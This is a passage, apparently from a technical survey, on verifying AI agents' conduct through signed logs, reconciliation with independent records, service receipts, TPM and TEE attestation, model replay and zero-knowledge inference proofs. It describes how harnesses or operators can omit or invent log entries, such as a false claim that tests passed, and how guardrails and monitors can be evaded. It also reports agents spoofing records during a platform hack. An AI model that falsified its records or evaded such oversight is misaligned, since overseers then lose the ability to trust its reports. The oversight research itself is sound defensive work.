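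Neither format is a finished standard. The conversation format is an IETF draft. These drafts last for at most six months, so the current version will expire around the end of February 2027 unless a new one replaces it. TRACE is not an IETF document, although it reuses several IETF formats. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that the company OPAQUE had contributed TRACE after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. According to TII (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work. In October, *Agentic process evidence* described TRACE version 0.2 as a "pre-ratification draft".

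For the April claim, the firm could use both formats, keeping each session in the conversation format and putting the hashes of the session's tool calls and of P-7 in a TRACE record. It would still have to issue the verdict separately, for example as an in-toto statement, because neither format has a standard field for whether the emails complied.

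## Omitted and false entries in a signed record

A signature ties the firm's April verdict to particular logs, and a checkpoint exposes later changes to those logs. Neither reveals an email that the harness never logged.

### Why a valid log can hide a violation

Suppose an auditor has only the agent's log for 14 April and a checkpoint that an outsider kept. The log lists two emails, a and b, each with a grant. At least two histories fit it:

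1. In the compliant history, the agent sent a and b. The harness recorded and signed both entries.
2. In the violating history, the agent also sent c, which had no grant. The harness recorded a and b exactly as before and wrote nothing about c.
3. Each hash and signature depends only on recorded entries, so the entries, hashes, signatures and checkpoint are identical in both histories.
4. The auditor's checks use nothing else, so they pass in both.
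5. "Supported" would be wrong in the violating history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the compliant one. The auditor can't tell which history occurred, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

Sequence numbers don't help, because the harness gives the next number to the next email it records. More frequent checkpoints don't help either, because c never enters the log.

The log in this example has integrity, since nobody has changed its entries, but it may be incomplete. Financial auditors make a similar distinction, testing separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the books contain every event.

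### What support requires

Zhao proves a general version of this argument from three main assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its records but never records an action that did not happen.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
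- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If two histories leave the same records but the claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both. Zhao uses this to show that a sound rule can return "supported" only with coverage, proof of authorisation, and a test of completeness that goes beyond integrity.

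Coverage means that independent records would reveal any violation the agent's log omits. If the agent could always have committed one more violation without changing those records, a sound rule could never return "supported". Even when the claim is true, adding an unapproved email that the harness omits would make it false without changing the records. The rule would return the same verdict in both cases, so it cannot return "supported" in either. The gateway's log provides coverage for P-7 because the extra email would appear in it. If the agent could also reach a webmail service, the gateway's log would no longer be enough, even if every entry were accurate.

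The independent records must also show that a person approved each action together with the arguments that determine its effect. For P-7, these arguments are the recipient and the attachment's hash. Suppose the agent sent the client a contract, but the authorization server recorded only that Alvarez approved an email to the client. The records would be the same whether Alvarez had approved the contract or an invoice, so no sound rule could return "supported".

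The integrity result follows from the coverage result. If omitting a violation would leave the independent records unchanged, signatures, hash chains and checkpoints on the agent's own entries cannot justify "supported", because the omission would not change them either. The auditor therefore has to test completeness against a different record.

Meeting these conditions is not enough for support, which also requires, for example, that no email can bypass the gateway. Zhao treats the gateway as independent because a different team at the firm runs it. A client who suspects that management could tell that team to edit the log would need a record from outside the firm.

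### A test with 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* in which Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made aider, a coding harness, write false records while it ran. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as the model and inserted code around the function that saves the model's replies. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of its record. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, stating that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed.

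A hash chain covered aider's record. A process outside the harness kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers then compared the record with the ledger.

| Check | Omitted replies found | Invented paragraphs found |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain over aider's own record | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Comparison with the outside ledger | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

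The chain verified in all 28 runs because it hashes whatever the harness writes, and the record was already false before the chain hashed it. The comparison raised no alarms on 28 ordinary aider runs. Dai and colleagues call this the easiest of their tests because they knew in advance what was false. The test demonstrates the problem on real software but cannot show how often harnesses write false records.

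The records also had omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once or included an unsupported argument, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Over 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records. SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of them, so most of the missing calls were never carried out. But an auditor checking whether the agent had tried something forbidden would not see these attempts.

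Careful reading does not replace a second record. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether the records had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Few operators have a second record to compare with the signed one. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

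### Refusing to act without a record

One remedy is fail-closed recording, in which the system refuses an action unless it has first stored a record of it. A fail-open system lets the action go ahead even if recording fails. Shaw's system, Oathpost, supports both but fails open by default, letting the action run and saving a note that no decision was available.

Fail-closed recording prevents accidental omissions. Without it, a policy service could approve an email and lose the record of that decision in a crash, even though the email was delivered. Shaw deliberately caused this kind of loss by setting the database to confirm each entry before it was safely on disk. Over five crashes, the database lost seven decisions that the service had already returned. Every hash chain still verified because only the newest entries were missing. With the normal setting, the database lost no decisions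 over five crashes.

Each entry took about 13 milliseconds, which is a small delay for one decision but limits the total rate. Oathpost adds entries to a customer's chain one at a time, so each chain could take at most about 77 entries per second. Only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds were spent waiting for the disk, so the riskier database setting would not have raised the limit much.

Distance from the database matters far more. When Shaw added a 50-millisecond delay in each direction, about one decision per second reached the agents' software, although 30 requests per second were arriving. With a 250-millisecond delay, the rate fell to about one decision every eight seconds.

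The other drawback is that the agent stops when the recorder does. In 75-second runs with a 20-second database outage, Oathpost refused about a quarter of all requests. Separate tests covered the whole path from agent to tool. Under the fail-closed setting, no call ran without a recorded permission, but a database crash blocked 199 of 2,183 legitimate calls. Anyone who could fill the recorder's disk could also stop the agent.

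Fail-closed recording doesn't work if an action can bypass the recorder. Proof of Execution addresses this by giving only one component the credentials to make changes. For the tests, Shaw instead assumed that every call goes through Oathpost, and also that the operator is honest. Up to several hundred of the newest entries in Shaw's exports were not yet covered by a checkpoint, so a dishonest operator could have deleted them without breaking the chain.

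### Matching two records

Reconciliation compares the agent's log with an independent one in both directions. For April, the auditor checks whether every delivery in the gateway's log also appears in the agent's log, then whether every email in the agent's log also appears in the gateway's log.

| In the agent's log | In the gateway's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent sent the email and the harness recorded it |
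| No | Yes | The harness omitted the email, or a person used the agent's account |
| Yes | No | The entry is false, the delivery failed, or the email took another route |
| No | No | There was no email, or it took a route that neither log covers |

The auditor has to match the recipient and attachment hash of each email across the two logs, because the totals can agree even when an entry is false. If the harness replaced its entry for an email to the press with one for an invented email to the client, both logs would contain the same number of emails.

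Dai and colleagues tested automatic reconciliation on 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, and set all the matching rules before the runs began. The reconciliation found 64 of 66 planted changes. On the 84 unaltered records, it reported only tool calls that SWE-agent had left out.

The comparison rules need exemptions because harnesses legitimately write some text to the record that never passes between them and the model. In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when the researchers used only the exemptions they had named beforehand, but only one after they looked at the records and added more exemptions. An auditor therefore needs time to adapt the rules to each harness, and an exemption added after an alarm could excuse an entry that is actually false.

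The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine passage succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the text had appeared at least once. A stricter version, which matched ledger entries to passages one to one, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. A log of emails needs the same restriction, or two entries could match a single delivery.

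The independent ledger can also contain false information from the harness. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed any failing test results to passing ones before they reached either the model or the record. The ledger's copy of the messages therefore contained the false results, but its record of programs also included each program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded. These codes exposed the false results in all 11 runs where tests had failed, which a ledger of messages alone would have missed.

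None of this helps if the operator can rewrite both logs. To address this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and the copies matched the ledger exactly. These copies can confirm what the model requested, but the provider cannot directly see whether an email left the firm.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The service that receives a request can sign the record instead. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol for this called Sello. It protects the agent's owner, the party the agent works for, when someone else may control the computers it runs on. The protocol has four main steps:

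1. The agent calls a service and presents an authorization token. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the issuer's signature on the token prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts this for the owner and signs it with its own key.
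4. The service submits the receipt to a public transparency log, where the owner can later find it by a hash of the token.

The agent and its operator cannot forge a receipt without a service's signing key. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. These times exclude sending the receipt to a real log. Each signed receipt occupied 467 bytes.

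An action that reaches no participating service leaves no receipt. This includes reading a confidential file on the agent's own machine or calling a service that has not adopted the protocol. If the client's mail server issued receipts but the newspaper's did not, there would be a receipt for the approved email to the client but none for the forbidden one to the press. In May 2026, Figuera reported that Sello had no adopters. Services have little reason to take on the work, since the benefit goes to the agent's owner.

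A service could also collude with the operator by signing a receipt for something that never happened, issuing none for something that did, or signing an old event again as a new one. If the claimed action would normally involve several services, a false receipt may stand out because the others have no matching receipts. An email to a single recipient can't be checked this way.

Receipts can also exist without reaching the person who needs them. If the log holds 20 receipts for a token and the log's operator returns ten, each of the ten passes every check. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log or use a log that signs a statement that its answer is complete. Services could also submit each receipt to several logs, and the owner could query all of them. The first version of Sello does not guarantee that the owner receives every receipt. For the document agent, the firm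 is the owner, so it would decrypt the receipts and could choose which to show its client.

### Entries for actions that never happened

Zhao's proofs assume that the audited party never invents an action, but the test with aider shows that a harness can do so. This has also happened outside planned tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and found small-scale spoofing in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, from a set of about 1,300.

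Invented actions matter most for policies that require the agent to do something. P-7 forbids unapproved emails, so the firm gains nothing by logging an email the agent never sent. But if another policy required the agent to scan every attachment for malware before sending it, a false entry for a scan would make a violation look like compliance.

The transcript might contain three entries about that scan: the model's statement that it scanned the file, a tool call to the scanner, and a result reporting no malware. The statement shows at most what the model wrote. If the harness wrote the other two entries, they are reliable only if it recorded the call and result accurately. The scanner's own log would be better evidence if the harness cannot write to it and each entry includes the file's hash. A kernel record could confirm that the scanner ran, but not necessarily which result it returned.

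Language models are poor at distinguishing an agent's own words from other evidence in a log. Dai and colleagues asked three models to explain what had happened in a run, quote their evidence and label its source. The models overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words. If the firm uses a model as a judge, its software should label who or what wrote each entry before passing the log to the judge.

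False entries could also make a compliant agent appear to have broken its policy. In the March case, the gateway recorded the email to the press, but people also used the agent's account, so only the agent's log identified the agent as the sender. The firm has no obvious reason to invent evidence against itself, but an employee who had sent the email by hand might add a false entry blaming the agent, if they could write to its log. Without Zhao's assumption, the email would not be enough to contradict the March claim unless another record, such as the gateway's note of which program sent it, showed that the agent was the sender.

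## Using hardware to show which software produced the record

A valid signature on the April log shows that someone used the monitor's private key, but not which program used it. If the firm swapped its declared monitor for a version that ignores emails to the press and gave that version the same key, every entry would still verify. Security chips and some processors can help by signing a statement of which software a machine loaded, using a key that the software itself cannot read.

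### Measured boot and signed quotes

The older method uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and a small set of registers. While the machine starts up, software cannot write a value of its choice to these registers. It can only extend a register, which means giving the chip a hash to combine with the value already there:

new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)

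Measured boot uses these registers to protect the chain of start-up hashes that Sailer and colleagues extended to applications. On the machine running the firm's monitor, each piece of start-up software would extend a register with the hash of the next piece before running it. The operating system would do the same with the hashes of the monitor and its policy file before starting the monitor.

The final register values depend on every component and the order in which they loaded. An altered monitor's hash would be in the register before the monitor ran its first instruction. The monitor could not remove the hash afterwards, because only a restart resets the register, and a restart repeats the measurements.

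An outside verifier obtains the register values through a quote. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce matches the one it sent, and compares the register values with those the declared software should produce.

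A matching quote describes what the machine loaded. If an administrator later alters the monitor in memory, the registers stay the same. The quote is also not tied to any particular log entry, so the firm could present a matching quote from one machine with a log from another.

### Tying an action to a quote

Sokolov proposes a composite attestation that connects a TPM quote to the outcome of an agent's action. Whoever requests a quote can include a short piece of extra data, which the TPM signs as part of the quote. Sokolov uses a hash of the action's outcome and the verifier's nonce. For an email, the outcome could be the log entry recording its delivery. If someone later changed the entry, it would no longer match the quote.

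The verifier gives a two-part verdict. It uses the action record to classify the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the quote to classify the platform as attested, contested (the registers don't match) or expired (the evidence is out of date). Sokolov is most interested in the combination of authorised and contested, where the record appears to show a permitted action but the machine was not in the state the operator claimed.

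Sokolov tried four cases on one workstation. The TPM had a register for the model's measurement, and the action record was authorised in every case.

| Case | What Sokolov did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | Requested a quote with a fresh nonce | Attested |
| Changed model | Extended the model's register with a different hash | Contested, although the signature was valid |
| Replayed quote | Presented the quote from the first case in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
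| Forged outcome | Presented a different outcome with the quote from the first case | Rejected before any verdict |

The results show that the components work together, but not how well a real machine would resist a dishonest operator. The TPM was a software emulator, so no hardware protected its keys. The model's measurement was a placeholder hash rather than the hash of a model file. Sokolov also made up the action record, and the verifier skipped several checks that a full one would perform, such as whether the chip's maker had certified its key.

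A deployment with a real TPM would face two further problems. First, the firm would have to hash the model's weights as it loaded them, and Sokolov notes that not every deployment does this. If the document agent uses a model hosted by another company, the weights never reach the firm's machine, so its TPM can't measure them. Second, a TPM signs whatever hash the software supplies. If another program on the machine could request quotes, it could get a valid one for an email that the agent never sent, so the measured software has to control which programs can request them.

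### Proof-of-Guardrail

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program so that the rest of the machine, including its administrators, cannot read or change the program's memory. This protects against changes made after loading, which a TPM does not detect. The TEE platform hashes the program when it loads and can sign this hash, called the program's measurement, on request.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a TEE to check a common kind of safety claim. A developer runs a private agent as an online service and tells users that a public guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs, is switched on. The users have no means of checking. The proposed system works in five steps:

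1. The developer loads a wrapper program into the TEE. The wrapper contains the open-source guardrail and its settings, and the platform records its measurement m.
2. The wrapper takes in the private agent as a secret input, so m does not cover the agent and users never see it.
3. When a user sends a message x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response r.
4. The wrapper requests a signed attestation that contains m and the hash d = H(x, r).
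5. The user checks the platform's signature, compares m with a measurement computed from the public code, and recomputes d from the message and the response.

If all three checks pass, the response came through a wrapper with that guardrail. The hash d is meaningful only because m identifies the code that computed it, and other code could have supplied any hash.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and chats on messaging platforms, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, AWS's TEE service, and offered it as a Telegram bot that users could ask for an attestation. One guardrail checked content with the safety model Llama Guard 3. The other, Loki, extracted factual claims from responses and checked them by searching the web.

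| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to the content test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Response to the factual test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to produce, and users could check one in about 5 milliseconds. These delays would hardly matter to someone waiting for a chatbot to reply, but the enclave made the agent much more expensive to run. It needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a server that could run the agent without a TEE. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave needs the more expensive server mainly because it keeps its whole software environment in memory.

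The researchers also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. The checks caught every change, which is expected if the implementation is correct, because each change breaks a hash or a signature.

The guardrail itself did much worse. On the content test, Llama Guard missed 46 per cent of unsafe items, and 41 per cent of the items it flagged were safe. A user could therefore have a valid attestation for a harmful response that the guardrail had checked and passed. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can make this more likely by searching in private for wording that gets past it, and every attestation will still verify. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users this way, and warn against advertising the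 system as proof of safety.

### Applying a TEE to the document agent

The same design could cover P-7. The firm would publish a wrapper that contains the P-7 monitor, checks each email against the log of grants, and records the verdict. The hash d would have to cover the recipient, the attachment's hash and the grant, because a hash of only the user's message and the agent's reply would leave out the tool calls. The list of the firm's own domains belongs in the measured settings for the same reason it belongs in the policy's hash.

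A client could then confirm that the declared monitor produced a given entry. To rule out a second agent that the firm runs outside the TEE, the client would also need evidence that only the wrapper held the password for the agent's mail account, as Proof of Execution requires of its effector.

### What a client still has to trust

The first party is whoever runs the TEE. Jin and colleagues trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys, and argue that developers who already host their agents on AWS do not have to trust anyone new. The agents' users did not choose AWS, though they may find it easier to trust than an unknown developer. When the TEE is built into a processor, the chip's manufacturer takes on much of this role. Sokolov accepts that hardware attestation changes who must be trusted but does not remove the need for trust.

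The second is any service outside the TEE. In the experiments, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on outside servers. The wrapper's code shows which service it contacts, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine one, but the attestation does not show which model that service used to answer. If the service replaced Llama Guard with a weaker model, m would stay the same.

The measured code also has to be sound. The private agent runs inside the enclave but isn't measured, so an agent that can execute commands there might switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only prompts and other material that cannot run as code. Someone also has to read the wrapper's code. Most users won't, and the researchers expect them to rely on a community's view of which guardrails are good.

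Because of physical attacks on server TEEs published in 2025 and 2026, a valid attestation no longer rules out forgery by someone with physical access to the machine. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the company's products are not meant to resist such attacks, and SecurityWeek reports the same position from AMD. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changes to the processor, and that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. The server's location therefore matters to the client. If the TEE is in the firm's own server room, the firm being examined has physical access to it. A cloud provider's data centre is better, provided that the client trusts the provider's guards and staff.

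### Replaying the model

P-7 does not mention the model, so an auditor can check the emails regardless of which model the agent runs. The model matters for other claims, such as that the agent still uses the version that passed the firm's tests. One way to support such a claim is for the company that hosts the model to run it inside a TEE. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the check then depends on particular processors and on the security of their maker's keys and firmware.

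A second method is replay, in which a checker runs the declared model again on the recorded input, with the same settings and random seed, and compares the outputs. This adds no work for the provider, but the checker has to do one more run per response.

Honest reruns can differ, which is also a problem for replays in Proof of Execution. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched token for token (a token is a word or part of one). The other four differed because the GPU did its arithmetic in a different order. One changed token can alter everything after it, so comparing whole texts may make a small difference look large. *DiFR* (2025) instead compares the output tokens with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, this almost perfectly separated honest outputs from those of a model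 compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money.

Replay suits some models much better than others. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) compared repeated outputs from nine models, scoring an exact match as 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Outputs from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average when compared with each other, so rerunning Kimi K2.5 would produce output only slightly closer to the original than another provider's model would.

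Zhou also calculates how much a series of successful replays can establish. Suppose that a substituted model would fail the comparison on a share p of prompts. It passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 1 per cent gives the largest p that remains plausible at 99 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

After 50 successful checks, p could still be about 9 per cent, or roughly 35 prompts out of 400. After 200 checks, it could be 2.3 per cent. Passing these checks is good evidence that a provider isn't routing most traffic to a cheaper model, but weak evidence that it hasn't altered the model to misbehave for a single client. The calculation also assumes the provider can't tell which prompts the checker will replay, so the checker should pick them at random from real traffic after the provider has committed to its records.

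Replaying one agent does not verify the input it received from another. If the document agent receives a summary from an unverifiable agent, a successful replay shows only that the declared model processed that summary. Zhou proves that in a chain of any length, if one agent is unverifiable, no agent after it can be verifiably linked to the original request.

Song points out that the checker needs the model's weights, the full input and the seed to run a replay. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, and they often have only part of the input because the provider may add hidden instructions. So only the provider, or someone it trusts with the weights, can run a replay for a closed model.

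### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof removes this obstacle. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that prevents it from changing them later. With each response, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, a swap that users can't reliably detect from the output.

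The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a prover has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, using arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, is among the fastest. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, after 39 minutes of preparation for each model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system from the same month that proved a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents.

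| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
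| What it checks by default | One token, with no random sampling | Every generated token, including sampling and where the reply stops |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overhead ratios use different baselines, so they do not show which system has lower overhead. The rows on coverage matter more for attestation. FlashProve's default proof covers a single token, and a provider could cut a reply short and the shortened reply would still verify. Sable covers the whole reply but, by Solberg's estimate, would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open models and auditors.

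Both systems also prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, since ordinary floating-point results vary from run to run. A provider has to serve that version for the proof to apply to what customers receive. In Sable's tests, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original model's in 86.3 per cent of positions. Song proposes to prove random samples of the normal computation instead, but at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

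Sampling can also be slow. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one response from a 70-billion-parameter model took about 13.9 hours, almost all of it spent running the whole-number version to produce the values that the proof covers. Checking the result took 46 seconds.

All of these proofs cover only the computation up to the model's output. A proof would still verify if the output were a request to email the contract to the press, and the harness could still carry out a different request from the one the model made. Because the proofs cost 41 to 94 times as much as running the model, a firm might reserve them for a few disputed responses. For P-7, the money is better spent on the monitor and the mail gateway.

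### A draft token for AI agents

Hardware measurements are easier to use if everyone records them in the same format. The Entity Attestation Token is an IETF format for such evidence, but it has no fields for AI models. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes some, including hashes of the model's weights and input policy, an identifier for the training data, the agent's capabilities and the addresses of the services it may call.

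An outer token, signed with a key in the hardware, can contain a token for the TEE, which contains one for the agent, which contains one for each model. Different owners can sign different layers, and a lead verifier can pass each layer to a specialist verifier that holds the right keys. If any layer fails, the lead verifier must reject the whole token unless the deployment's policy allows otherwise. For a hosted model, the token contains an identifier that the verifier compares with a statement from the provider.

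Hardware can support some fields better than others. A TEE can hash a file of weights, but it can't observe what data they were trained on months earlier. A signed token presents both in the same format, so the verifier has to know that the training field is only as reliable as its signer. The list of permitted services describes what the agent may do, but the draft has no field for what it did. A token for the document agent could identify the monitor's platform and include the hash of P-7, but the evidence about the April emails would have to come from the logs.

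Messous, who works at Huawei, published this version as an individual draft in February 2026, and it expired on 27 August. Its security considerations section is empty.

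## How verifiers and relying parties check and use a claim

Suppose the client appoints an auditor to check the firm's claim for April. The auditor has the signed claim, the text of P-7 with its list of domains, the three logs, and the checkpoints that an outsider collected during the month. Once the auditor and the firm have agreed on the decision rule, the check has seven steps:

1. Signer: verify the signature with a public key that the auditor already holds for the firm, and find out whether the firm has revoked that key.
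2. Policy: hash P-7 and its list of domains, compare the result with the hash in the claim, and confirm that version 3 was in force throughout April.
3. Freshness: confirm that the claim has not expired and that the information about revoked keys is current.
4. Logs: compute the root of each log, then compare the roots and the numbers of entries with the claim and with the outsider's final checkpoints.
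5. Coverage: establish whether any email could have left without passing through the mail gateway, and match the gateway's log with the agent's.
6. Verdict: apply the decision rule to every email.
7. Result: sign a statement of the verdict, the checks behind it and any missing record.

This order saves work because a wrong policy hash takes seconds to find, while matching thousands of emails takes much longer. But a failed step doesn't always end the check. Even if the auditor finds in step 5 that an email could have bypassed the gateway, the auditor should go on to step 6, because an unapproved email in the gateway's log could still contradict the claim. If a root fails to match in step 4, the firm has supplied different logs from the ones behind its claim, and the auditor should report that as a finding in itself.

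### Stolen keys and old evidence

A valid signature may not come from the firm if someone has stolen its key. Suppose the firm signs the April claim on 2 May, a thief copies the key on 15 May, and the firm revokes it on 20 May. The thief could sign a different claim and backdate it to 2 May, and both signatures would verify. A transparency-log receipt from before 15 May would show that the genuine claim existed before the theft. Without one, the auditor should ask the firm to sign the claim again with a new key.

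In Proof of Execution, Rhodes and Kang give each certificate a current status (active, suspended or revoked) in addition to its finding about the past. Revoking a certificate does not change that finding. An auditor needs to check both the finding and the status.

Sokolov lists the three mechanisms for freshness in RFC 9334:

- A timestamp gives the time at which the attester produced the evidence. The verifier has to trust the attester's clock.
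- A nonce works as it does in a TPM quote. It needs no clock, but it does need an exchange of messages for every check.
- An epoch identifier is a value that a separate service sends to everyone at intervals. Evidence that contains the latest identifier cannot be older than that identifier, and one broadcast serves many attesters.

The outsider's dated checkpoints show that the April log entries already existed in April. A nonce sent by the auditor in June would add little, because the firm's reply would show only that the firm signed something in June. The nonce is more useful in step 3, where it stops the firm from answering a question about revoked keys with an old, reassuring reply.

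### Tiers for the result

Two IETF drafts propose a common vocabulary for attestation results. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* defines four tiers, and the other draft defines a format for them. Both describe the trustworthiness of a platform, so the last column of this table only illustrates how an auditor might apply the tiers to an agent's conduct.

| Tier | Meaning | Possible finding on the April claim |
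|---|---|---|
| None | The verifier makes no assertion | Undecidable, because an hour of the grant log is missing |
| Affirming | The evidence meets the verifier's standard | Supported |
| Warning | The evidence gives some cause for concern | Supported, but several checkpoints arrived late |
| Contraindicated | The evidence counts against trusting the attester | Contradicted |

Sokolov explains that "none" means the appraisal was inconclusive. A client whose software rejected only contraindicated results would therefore accept a claim that nobody had managed to check, so the client has to decide in advance how to handle each tier.

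A tier also doesn't show how many violations the verifier found. One unapproved email or 400 would make the claim contraindicated, so the result should also list the emails and any missing records. The tier doesn't show whether the result is still current, either. Sokolov treats expiry as a separate condition because an affirming result can become too old to rely on even if the verifier's findings haven't changed.

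### Passports and background checks

The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334) describes two common patterns for getting a result to the relying party. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the result directly.

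With a passport, the auditor checks the claim about April once, and the firm can show the result to all its clients without the auditor needing to know who they are. But the firm controls which results the clients see. If one auditor found the claim undecidable and another found it supported, the firm could show only the favourable result. It could also keep showing a result that an auditor had since withdrawn, unless clients asked that auditor whether the result was still valid.

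A background check lets the client choose the verifier and see the answer, whatever it is. However, every client may start a new check, and the evidence is confidential because the gateway's log lists emails to other clients. The firm could encrypt the logs so that the client forwards a file only the auditor can read.

In both patterns, the client still needs the auditor's public key from a source other than the firm.

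### A gate for code written by agents

The client in these examples reads a result weeks after the agent acted. Software can use evidence sooner, by blocking any action that lacks it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog propose such a gate for code that agents write.

The system stores the log of each agent session in a registry. When someone commits the code, which means saving a set of changes to its repository, the system signs a statement with the hash of the commit and the hash of every session log it has collected for it. Before the code goes into production, the gate does the following:

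1. It checks that an authorised signer signed the statement and that the statement is of the expected type.
2. It looks up the commit that is about to ship and compares its hash with the one in the statement.
3. It hashes each session log and compares the result with the statement.
4. It applies the operator's policy, which might require an approved model and a named human reviewer.

The gate blocks the change if the statement is missing, a hash or signature is wrong, or the evidence fails the policy. For example, a rule that requires a reviewer would block a commit from an agent that worked alone, because the statement lists no reviewer.

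The gate has to report missing evidence as a failure. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a required check counts as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". A gate that reported "skipped" for a commit without evidence would therefore let that commit through.

It is much harder for the gate to detect that some of the evidence is missing. If three sessions edited the code and the system recorded only two, the statement would contain two correct hashes and could pass every check. A rule that only requires a reviewer's name can also be too weak. In the paper's example of a developer working with an agent, the same person owns and reviews the change, so this rule would accept the developer's own name. A policy that requires a second person to review the code must compare the owner and reviewer fields.

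If someone discovers after the code ships that a tool was malicious, the operator can also search the logs for sessions that used it and trace them to the affected commits. Kainan and Hershman report no trial, so there are no figures for how often the gate would block good code or let bad code through.

### Separately signed preconditions

The gate relies mainly on one signed account of the agent's work. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) instead proposes institutional attestation, in which several independent services each confirm one fact before an agent may act. The approach is modelled on how institutions control people with dangerous powers. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a check for drug interactions, whatever the doctor's reasons for prescribing it.

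An agent that wants to deploy software goes through five steps:

1. It declares its intention to a central hub, which returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the statements it needs.
2. It collects signed statements from the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each signature covers the service's findings, the request's identifier and an expiry time.
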